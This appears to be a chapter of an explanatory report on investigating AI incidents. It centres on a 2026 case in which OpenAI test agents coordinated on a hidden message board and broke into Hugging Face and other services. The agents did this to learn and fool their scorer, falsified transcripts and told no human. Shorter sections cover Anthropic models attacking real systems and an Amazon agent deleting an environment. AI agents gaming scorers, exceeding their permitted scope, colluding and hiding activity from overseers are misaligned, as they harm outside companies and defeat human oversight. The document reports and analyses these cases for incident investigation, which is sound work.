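METR had worked under similar redaction terms at OpenAI that summer, on a larger incident. Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had assigned them tasks from ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program to get the flag. Over the next ten weeks, the public account changed on who was responsible, how many agents took part, when the behavior began and what the agents' goal was.

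### The July 4 outage

A week before the intrusion, OpenAI repaired damage that ExploitGym agents had done to its own systems. Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic brought down an internal service that supplies software packages. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in on July 5. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses they had found and told the vendor. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By July 8, the agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board where they left notes for one another.

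Responders had found and fixed the way the agents got in. They had not established why agents in a test were taking over a service and writing to each other, so the fix left that behavior in place. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem.

Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and also noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand what it meant when they handled the July outage.

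The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, wrote that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages during the cleanup, while OpenAI wrote that it preserved the service's storage. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI kept a copy of the messages. They were probably the best available evidence of what the agents were trying to do, so deleting the only copy would have been a serious loss.

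### Hugging Face's first disclosure

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and cut off the agents on July 13. Three days later, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" and wrote that it did not know which model was behind it.

Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers.

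Most of this account was correct, including how the agents entered, that they took credentials, and that they worked from many short-lived environments. But Hugging Face wrongly assumed that someone was deliberately attacking it, using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. The logs recorded what the agents did to the company's servers, which is poor evidence of who had started them or why. Hugging Face had little to retract because it had said that it could not identify the model.

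### OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and responders linked it to an ExploitGym run. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account.

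The alert that led to this discovery concerned the agents' actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had not contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, naming GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable pre-release model. It said the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions, and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution".

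OpenAI called its findings preliminary, but it presented two claims with about the same confidence even though the evidence for them differed greatly in strength. The claim that its agents were responsible was based on matching credentials, address and account, which would be hard to explain in any other way. OpenAI made the claim about motive roughly a day after it had connected the two events, well before anyone had read most of the transcripts. It did not mention the July 4 outage in the announcement.

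A week later, OpenAI added that the pre-release model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other companies' services.

### The August 5 conference talk

Two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that they traced its origins to May 7, more than two months before the intrusion. According to Willison's timeline of the talk, agents began leaving each other notes in May, after OpenAI accidentally gave them tasks they could not complete. On June 11, OpenAI began training the "highly persistent" model that later led the attack, which could read what earlier models had written.

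Willison was unsure whether the May run was training or only a test. OpenAI confirmed in its August 26 report that the run was training. The difference matters because training can reinforce an improper shortcut that earns a good score.

### The two reports of August 26

OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on the same day as a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report covered the security failures, the models' training and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focused on what the agents did and why.

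**Number of agents.** Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with an earlier belief that there were one or two agents. People may have confused models with agents, because OpenAI had named two models in July without saying how many copies of each were running. OpenAI gave no count in its report, but it told the newspaper that METR's figure was accurate.

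The figure of 700 includes agents that only did preparatory work, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research prototype, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

**Motive.** OpenAI still described the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

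METR's explanation fits the evidence better. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks, so they already had the answers. Many were also convinced that they could not complete their own task as instructed. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag in the permitted way, and they hoped to find details of that check in other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

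The two explanations overlap, because an agent that downloads private test data could be looking for either solutions or clues about scoring. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack quickly, which Wijk and colleagues also attribute partly to a general inclination to help their peers. But the two explanations lead to different repairs. Moving the solutions somewhere safer would not have helped much against agents that already had them, whereas removing the impossible tasks would have taken away their main reason to cheat.

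OpenAI's figures support that correction. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, but the agents evidently turned to the board when they were stuck.

There is also much less doubt about whether these agents were mistaken than there was with Anthropic's models. They did not claim that Hugging Face was part of a simulation. One noted that an attack on outside systems was beyond its scope but continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it." An agent that had misunderstood the rules probably would not have written that. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

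**Training.** OpenAI blamed the incident on a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. But when it reviewed earlier training runs, it found that cheating and improper probing of the surrounding systems had both increased as training went on. The models had sometimes earned rewards for this behavior. Anthropic had looked for a similar trend in biased reasoning and found none. OpenAI's finding makes it less likely that the incident depended on unusual circumstances, since an agent with those habits would probably have misbehaved in other tests too.

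OpenAI also ran something close to a but-for test. It built a new evaluation of how often a model compromises systems outside its task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that customers use. This suggests the bare test setup contributed a great deal. OpenAI described the experiments as preliminary, and METR's assignment did not include checking them.

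The report also disclosed the missed warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with them. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It estimated that the monitoring it had since installed on agents' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion.

### The September findings

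OpenAI had disclosed that on May 13 an agent used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that the agents had also taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers from as early as May 13, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing the network for weaknesses.

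Nobody found evidence that this probing had succeeded or that it was part of the July intrusion. Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the later attack if it had noticed the activity in May. That is possible, but the tests might have continued or soon resumed anyway, as they did each time OpenAI noticed related behavior, in late May, on June 27 and on July 5.

A second outside group, Swarm traces, published *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* on September 25. The investigation began when three people at a startup called Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. They followed public web links and recovered more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own evidence and said the pieces were duplicates of ones it already had, but it had not known about the list of links,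 which had been public for over two months.

These discoveries added to the known facts without overturning the August explanation, but they weaken confidence that OpenAI had found everything. Claims Journal cited two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' activity on RubyGems, a software repository, only after an outside safety group found it.

| Question | Earlier account | Later account |
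|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | An unidentified attacker (Hugging Face, July 16) | OpenAI's own agents, during a test (OpenAI, July 21) |
| How many agents took part? | One or two, as many people understood it in July | About 700 (Wijk and colleagues, August 26) |
| When did it start? | The weekend of July 11 (Hugging Face, July 16) | May 7 (OpenAI's talk, August 5); probing of Hugging Face from May 13 (Wiedermann-Moeller, September) |
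| What did the agents want? | The test's solutions (OpenAI, July 21, repeated August 26) | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked (Wijk and colleagues, August 26) |

The attack that compromised Hugging Face's servers began on July 11, but later accounts put the start in May, partly because they counted the behavior that led to the attack. OpenAI's list of events even includes a file that an agent wrote to the package service on April 20, though a single stray file is weak evidence about the cause.

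### How METR's investigation developed

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but worked there for six, over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, six of which resembled ones in the framework METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behavior.

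METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators needed this access because most transcripts were extremely long, often running to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

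The investigators began their first visit, from July 29 to 31, with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and then the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. Many entries were fragments of files, so the full set amounted to over 70,000 messages and files. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the material was. On August 3 they proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI said it would take too long to assemble, so the investigators agreed to go ahead without it and describe the gaps.

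**Second visit, August 5 and 6.** With more time, the investigators worked out approximate times for the agents' actions and began tracing messages to the agents that had written them. The tracing showed that the 285 or so transcripts they had by then were missing much of the relevant activity. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find the authors of only three of those in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

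OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a natural way to start, but it could have missed agents that shaped the plan without carrying out the recognizable steps. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination had been.

During the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts. The investigators already had some of these, and their collection now totaled about 1,300. A simple search had selected every ExploitGym run that touched the main board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and this time traced 99 to an agent in the collection. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the board's activity.

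The larger collection changed the investigators' account of the attack as well as the percentages. They could now reconstruct the order of events and see that the attack had grown out of a wider effort to cheat the scorer. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. They had previously thought it was a stage of some joint project.

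They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts, which an earlier automated search for deception had missed completely. If METR had published the version it finished on August 7, the report would have relied on less than a third of the relevant activity and would not have mentioned the falsification. Waiting another 19 days greatly improved the findings, but by then the public had gone five weeks with OpenAI's first explanation of the motive.

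### Limits of METR's findings

OpenAI set the investigation to cover June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The investigators could not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and staff performed. OpenAI is therefore the only source for much of what happened before the intrusion, including the June 27 decision to let the test continue.

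They also had no access to the research prototype that accounted for most of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out the resampling that Anthropic later used. METR's explanation of the motive depends on what agents wrote to themselves and each other. That is better evidence than a single transcript, since hundreds of agents discussed the same plan and acted on it, but nobody has tested the explanation by experiment.

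Three people could not read that much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to check. The investigators ran twelve searches across the full collection but lacked time to make much use of the results from three of them.

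These analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested the first might have made it sound too alarming, because other agents on the board had approved the action. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

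At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done. Those the investigators found were small, obvious trials that seemed intended to fool the scorer, not people. More skillful changes would be harder to find, so 7% is a minimum. The two August reports seem to conflict on this point. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, whereas METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be correct if the graders and monitors use a different record. Neither report settles this, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

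### The dispute over independence

METR itself disclosed much of the evidence against the investigation's independence. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, provided the computing credits and could remove any non-public information. It limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, although the private version had more than a hundred. It also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

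METR depends on good relations with AI companies. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgments during drafting, editing and redaction. Readers can't tell which judgments were affected. Companies that take part in an NTSB investigation have no veto over its report.

OpenAI's wider disclosures have also drawn criticism. Claims Journal reported that lawmakers and safety advocates were asking whether anyone had identified the full extent of the incidents. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, argued that developers should release more data when their agents affect other companies' systems. Outsiders could then check a developer's account of an incident without the developer's permission.

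METR argues that early access was worth these compromises. OpenAI brought the investigators in while its own inquiry was under way, let its researchers talk to them, and shared over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted. The investigators say they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also state at the front of their report that, apart from redactions they describe in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

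The record supports much of this defense. METR's published account gave a different motive from OpenAI's and reported the falsified transcripts. METR's questions also improved the evidence, since OpenAI assembled the larger collection after METR had shown how incomplete the first one was. A fully independent investigator who arrived in September and accepted the original 285 transcripts could still have been wrong about what happened.

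The defense is much weaker for the subjects that OpenAI kept out of scope. Early access did not let METR test OpenAI's account of the training or of the missed warnings, where a company has the most reason to be generous to itself. OpenAI's report was fairly candid about both, but readers have to take that on trust. A later investigation could still go further, because OpenAI locked the research prototype away instead of deleting it. If OpenAI gave outsiders access, they could re-run the prototype from the moment the agents turned to Hugging Face, tell it that no one would check how it had obtained its flag, and see whether it still attacked.

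## What goes wrong when a cause is named too early or too late?

METR improved on OpenAI's early account of its agents' motive, but many first accounts never get that kind of scrutiny, and they can bias the people who are supposed to check them. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because whatever caused the first incident may cause another in the meantime.

### How a first account biases an investigation

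Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information one receives. Confirmation bias, as *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains, starts from a hypothesis. Someone who has adopted one looks for evidence that supports it, interprets ambiguous evidence in its favor and discounts evidence against it. Suppose the retailer's engineer hears the spokesperson blame the model. Anchoring would make her slow to lower her estimate of the model's role. Confirmation bias would lead her to search the transcript for more of the model's errors and leave the vendor's list of changes unread.

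*Investigating Industrial Investigators* (MacLean, 2010) tested this on 39 professional workplace investigators. Each read one of two reports, which said that either a worker or a tire had a poor safety record, and practiced explaining how that worker or tire could have caused an incident. Sixteen also took a short lesson on tunnel vision. All 39 then read the same accident summary, which implicated the worker and the tire about equally, and divided 100% of the cause among the worker, the tire and other factors. They divided it again after seeing two more pieces of evidence, one against the worker and one against the tire.

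| Poor safety record, and training | Investigators | First judgment (worker / tire) | After more evidence (worker / tire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, no lesson | 12 | 69% / 16% | 61% / 20% |
| Tire, no lesson | 11 | 26% / 51% | 45% / 36% |
| Worker, with lesson | 6 | 32% / 32% | 35% / 34% |
| Tire, with lesson | 10 | 41% / 29% | 53% / 23% |

Without the lesson, investigators mostly blamed whichever one had the bad record. On average, they rated both new pieces of evidence as slightly supporting what they already thought, even though the two pointed in different directions. That may be reasonable, since many of them had assigned some of the cause to each. The groups were small, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the first two rows is large. The investigators believed that the safety records had slightly helped them.

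The second row also shows a shift toward seeing the worker as the cause as evidence came in. MacLean attributes this to a general tendency to explain events by people's conduct instead of their circumstances. The lesson seems to have helped with the bias investigators knew about, but not with this one. MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, found that professionals were more inclined than students to attribute incidents to human error, yet felt confident that they were objective.

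Hindsight bias causes further trouble, because knowing how an event ended makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found over 800 articles on the bias, and notes that safety experts often blame it for investigations that overlook complexity. The instruction "clear out duplicate accounts" would have looked routine on the evening of the incident, but it looks obviously dangerous to someone who knows that 40,000 records are gone.

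A related problem, outcome bias, is judging a decision by its result. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, asked 212 people, 41 of them experts in patient safety or investigation, to judge three hospital incidents. The events and the investigation's findings stayed the same, and only the patient's outcome varied, from little or no harm to severe harm or death. Judgments were modestly harsher when the outcome was worse. On a five-point scale, the average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 for the mildest outcome to 3.25 for a death. The proportion of people who chose at least one punitive recommendation rose from 19% to 29%, and among the experts the number rose from six to ten.

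Investigators may also stop too soon, often because they have found something they can fix or someone they can blame. In MacLean's experiment, everyone had the same sparse evidence, but participants who had not taken the lesson felt they needed less additional information than those who had. After the July 4 outage, OpenAI stopped at a factor it could fix, and its repair left the agents' behavior in place.

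These habits are hard to correct. MacLean and Schael, in *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, had investigators and students separate a witness's opinions from potential facts. Doing this before judging the statement helped them tell the two apart but did not change their views on what caused the event.

### The 2021 Tesla crash in Spring, Texas

On April 17, 2021, a Tesla Model S left the road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned, killing the two men inside. Local police soon said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, according to Shepardson and Jin of Reuters. The statement raised questions about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and drew wide media coverage.

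Responders found neither man in the driver's seat, and the police inferred from where the men were after the crash and the fire where they had been before. In its preliminary report of May 10, the NTSB (2021) described tests of a similar car on the same road and warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause. That October, the NTSB reported that both the driver's seat and the passenger seat had been occupied, based on data from the car's recorder and damage to the steering wheel.

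The NTSB released its final report in February 2023. It concluded that the driver had apparently moved to the back seat after hitting the air bag, and that Autopilot could not have been in use because the street had no lane lines (Fortune, 2023). Engadget's *NTSB* adds that the car sped up from 39 to 67 mph just before the crash. The board identified the probable cause as speeding, alcohol impairment and failure to control the car.

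Investigators took six months to publicly contradict the police account and almost 22 months to name a cause. In the meantime, Tesla was under suspicion for a crash in which its software played no part, and the public discussed driverless cars when a warning about drinking and speed would have been more useful. The police could have avoided most of this by reporting only where they found the men.

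### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many of the world's websites, also started with a wrong explanation but corrected it the same day. When sites began returning errors, its engineers suspected that someone was flooding the network with traffic, for several reasons (Cloudflare, 2025). The network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal fault. The company's status page, which runs on entirely separate systems, went down at the same time. There had also been a recent series of very large attacks.

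The real cause was a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. It made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file used by a machine-learning model that estimates whether visitors are bots. The file exceeded a built-in limit, which crashed the software that routes traffic. The errors came and went because the database rebuilt the file every five minutes, and only some of its machines had received the change. The status page had failed by coincidence.

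Customers saw the first errors at 11:28. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the trigger, and by 14:30 they had restored most traffic by putting back an older version. They spent some of the first two hours on the attack theory, but Cloudflare's timeline does not show how much. They also spent time on a storage service that seemed to be the source of the problem but turned out to be affected by it.

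The suspicion was reasonable, since an attack would have explained both the errors and the status page. Cloudflare could correct itself quickly because it controlled the evidence and could test its next idea directly. It restored the old file, watched the service recover, and published a full account that day, beginning with a statement that no attack had occurred. Few AI investigations will have a test that decisive, because a model's behavior varies between runs.

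### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. AP (2026) reported that the strike killed over 100 children. Critics quickly suspected AI. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), they were reacting to reports that the US had used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. These were reasons to ask about AI, but they weren't evidence of how the military had chosen this target.

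Eleven days after the strike, The New York Times reported a military investigation's preliminary findings that the US was responsible and that the targeting data were out of date, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Officers had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labeled the school as part of the neighboring military base, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*. The Washington Post (2026), which also interviewed people about the role of AI, similarly described a probable intelligence error on the target list.

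This did not settle whether AI had contributed. On March 12, a ScheerPost (2026) commentary asked why nobody had double-checked the old data before it entered "an AI‑driven kill chain". Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed a school at the site, but analysts missed these signs or failed to record them. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

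The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. The military plans strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which can suggest and rank targets and uses language models such as Claude to summarize documents. But a fixed site like this one would normally come from a list that people had compiled over decades, so any software would have started from the wrong label. The stronger argument against AI is that if software cuts planning from hours or days to minutes, reviewers may have less time to question an old entry. The reported findings don't establish whether that happened at Minab. Albergotti's conclusion is itself an early attribution, and it depends heavily on accounts of how the military usually selects targets.

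AP reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings more than 120 days after the strike. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) described a CNN story in which three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If they are right, the early focus on AI drew attention away from a decision made by people. Amnesty International USA still wanted the investigation to cover AI, noting that Anthropic's chief executive had said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets. Without an official account, outsiders cannot confirm or rule out a role for AI, and the families of the dead have to rely on leaks.

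### The outage linked to Amazon's Kiro

In the opposite kind of dispute, Amazon Web Services (AWS) denies that its own AI caused a 13-hour outage of a system its customers use in mid-December 2025. In early 2026, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter who said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

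According to The Standard, Amazon replied that the event was brief and resulted from "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It called AI's involvement a coincidence because the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo countered that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an AI agent did. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that the tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents.

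Nobody seems to dispute that Amazon's agent, Kiro, made the change or that its permissions were too broad. Removing either condition would have prevented the outage, so the argument is about which to call the cause. Amazon's point that a person could have done the same shows that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, but not that the agent added no risk. That depends on whether Kiro would delete the whole environment more often than a competent engineer with the same task and permissions. Finding out would take the transcript and many re-runs, which only Amazon can provide.

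Amazon has a product to protect, and the people who blamed Kiro did so anonymously. Whether Kiro was at fault may not matter much to AWS, because peer review would catch a reckless change by a person or an agent. It matters more to other companies that use Kiro, because if the agent is unusually willing to delete things, they need a warning about the tool as well as advice on access controls.

### The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

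Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and the crashes killed 346 people, according to FlightGlobal. In the 19 weeks between them, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learned enough about the first crash to predict others, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying.

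The software at fault, MCAS, automatically pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. On the Lion Air jet, that sensor was wrong by 21 degrees. The preliminary investigation found that the false readings had activated MCAS more than 20 times and that the pilots had lost control, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*.

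Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on November 6, 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both described the repeated nose-down movements and referred pilots to an existing procedure. Neither mentioned MCAS, which Boeing had not told pilots about. The *Final Committee Report*, produced in 2020 by the Democratic majority of the House Transportation Committee, concluded that Boeing and the FAA "appeared predisposed to blame the pilots".

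On December 3 the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, The Columbian reported. The House Transportation Committee says the estimate covered 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years and already accounted for the emergency directive. The estimate also assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly.

A rough calculation suggests why the figure may not have alarmed everyone who saw it. If the 15.4 crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 × 30 = 144,000 aircraft-years, there would be one crash per 9,350 aircraft-years. The FAA expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019. Some 350 aircraft flying for seven months would total about 204 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the fix would have been about 2%. But this result depends on the assumption about pilots. If half of them had failed to respond correctly,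 the expected number of crashes before July would have been about 1.1.

Boeing already had evidence against that assumption. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA. An independent review later criticized the FAA's method because it used subjective judgments in place of data.

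The FAA could have grounded the aircraft until Boeing fixed it, but chose not to. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the crashes, bringing the worldwide fleet to 387. In late November, Boeing officials told American Airlines pilots that a fix might take about six weeks. On February 14, 2019, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. An FAA report on MCAS had also found Boeing's information too unclear and incomplete for a reviewer to understand how the system worked. Managers were still reviewing the report when the second aircraft crashed, according to The Columbian.

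Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, defended the decision at a hearing in December 2019 by saying that "we really didn't know what the root cause of the accident" was. This was true in a narrow sense, because Indonesia's final report took a year and investigators still had to learn how a repair shop had let the faulty sensor through and how the many simultaneous warnings had affected the crew. But Dickson later wrote that when the FAA issued its directive, nine days after the crash, it had already decided that the permanent remedy was to redesign MCAS. The FAA knew the mechanism and the remedy, and only had to decide whether passengers should fly before the redesign was ready.

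Bahrami offered a different defense, that pilots are part of the system and the FAA relies on them to handle failures. This is a normal principle in aircraft design, but it was a poor one to rely on here because a crew had just failed to handle this fault and the FAA was about to estimate that other crews would too.

According to 2LT, some FAA engineers wanted to ground the 737 Max after its second crash because the two accidents looked similar, but officials at headquarters declined. The officials had some grounds for doubt, since the inspector general found that the initial data lacked detail and that some information suggested MCAS might not be involved (Phelps, *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*). The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the crash, long before anyone had finished investigating it (Aerospace America, 2019).

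### Comparing the two errors

A wrong early attribution first harms whoever it names. Tesla could defend itself, but the Lion Air pilots could not because they were dead. It can also harm people outside the dispute if the real cause goes unrepaired while everyone looks elsewhere. Delay mostly harms people who don't know they are at risk, such as the passengers who boarded Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The companies and officials who decide to wait are often harmed much less, at least at first. Boeing, for example, went on delivering aircraft.

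Correcting an early claim is easy when someone holds decisive evidence and is willing to publish it. Cloudflare needed a few hours, and Anthropic took six weeks to revise its account of its models' intrusions. Correction is much slower when the evidence is hard to interpret, as in Spring, or when the organization that holds it stays silent, as the Pentagon has over Minab. Even after a correction, some people will have heard only the first version. Still, a company can retract a statement and police can clear a suspect, while some harms from delay, such as a second crash or the loss of logs that expire while investigators wait, can't be undone.

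Delay is the worse error when the danger is continuing and severe. Once the danger has passed or been contained, waiting to name a cause does far less harm. The Texas police would have lost almost nothing by waiting for the data recorder. Acting early has drawbacks too. The grounding of the MAX lasted until November 2020, but the FAA could lift it once Boeing had made its changes.

Delay is also harder to blame on any one person. Reporters can quote a police officer's mistaken statement back to him, but the FAA never told the committee which of its senior leaders had known about the December estimate. An official who worries mainly about public embarrassment therefore has a reason to wait, even when waiting is more dangerous.

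The two errors can also reinforce each other. Blaming the Lion Air pilots made the crash look isolated, so it was easier to leave the aircraft in service. A company that attributes an AI incident to a careless user could make the same mistake and keep running an agent that will repeat the failure.

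## How is a cause traced across several companies?

When several companies contribute to an incident, each can usually explain it by pointing to a real failure at another. The retailer can blame the vendor for making deletions permanent, the vendor can blame the retailer for its broken backup, and both can blame the developer's model. Each explanation is true but leaves out what the company giving it could have done differently.

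Such statements are hard to check because no company can see all the evidence, and none has to share its records unless a contract or court requires it. Contracts can also leave some duties unassigned. The vendor may have promised to keep the delete function working and the retailer to configure it safely, but no one may have agreed to announce changes or ask about them. The first company to publish has an advantage because reporters and customers tend to adopt its description, and the others then have to argue against it. But a contractor may prefer to wait if most of its income comes from the companies it would have to contradict.

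### Anthropic and Irregular

Irregular, which tests unreleased models for the leading AI developers, was in that position in July 2026. It had built the exercises in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems, and neither company controlled every part of these tests.

| Part of the test | Who controlled it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Irregular | The environment had an open internet connection |
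| Scenario | Irregular | In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website |
| Prompt | Anthropic | It told the model there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search |
| Model | Anthropic | It attacked real systems despite signs that they were real |
| Monitoring | Both | Neither company noticed while the runs were under way |

The open connection made the prompt false, and nobody checked one against the other. Anthropic says neither company knew about the connection until its July review. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching live would have had plenty of time to step in.

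Both the internet connection and the prompt probably pass the but-for test. Anthropic believes isolated environments would have prevented the incidents. It also thinks Claude would likely have stayed off the internet if the prompt had been clear about which systems were in scope. Either company could therefore show that the harm depended on the other's mistake, but this would not reduce its own part in the harm.

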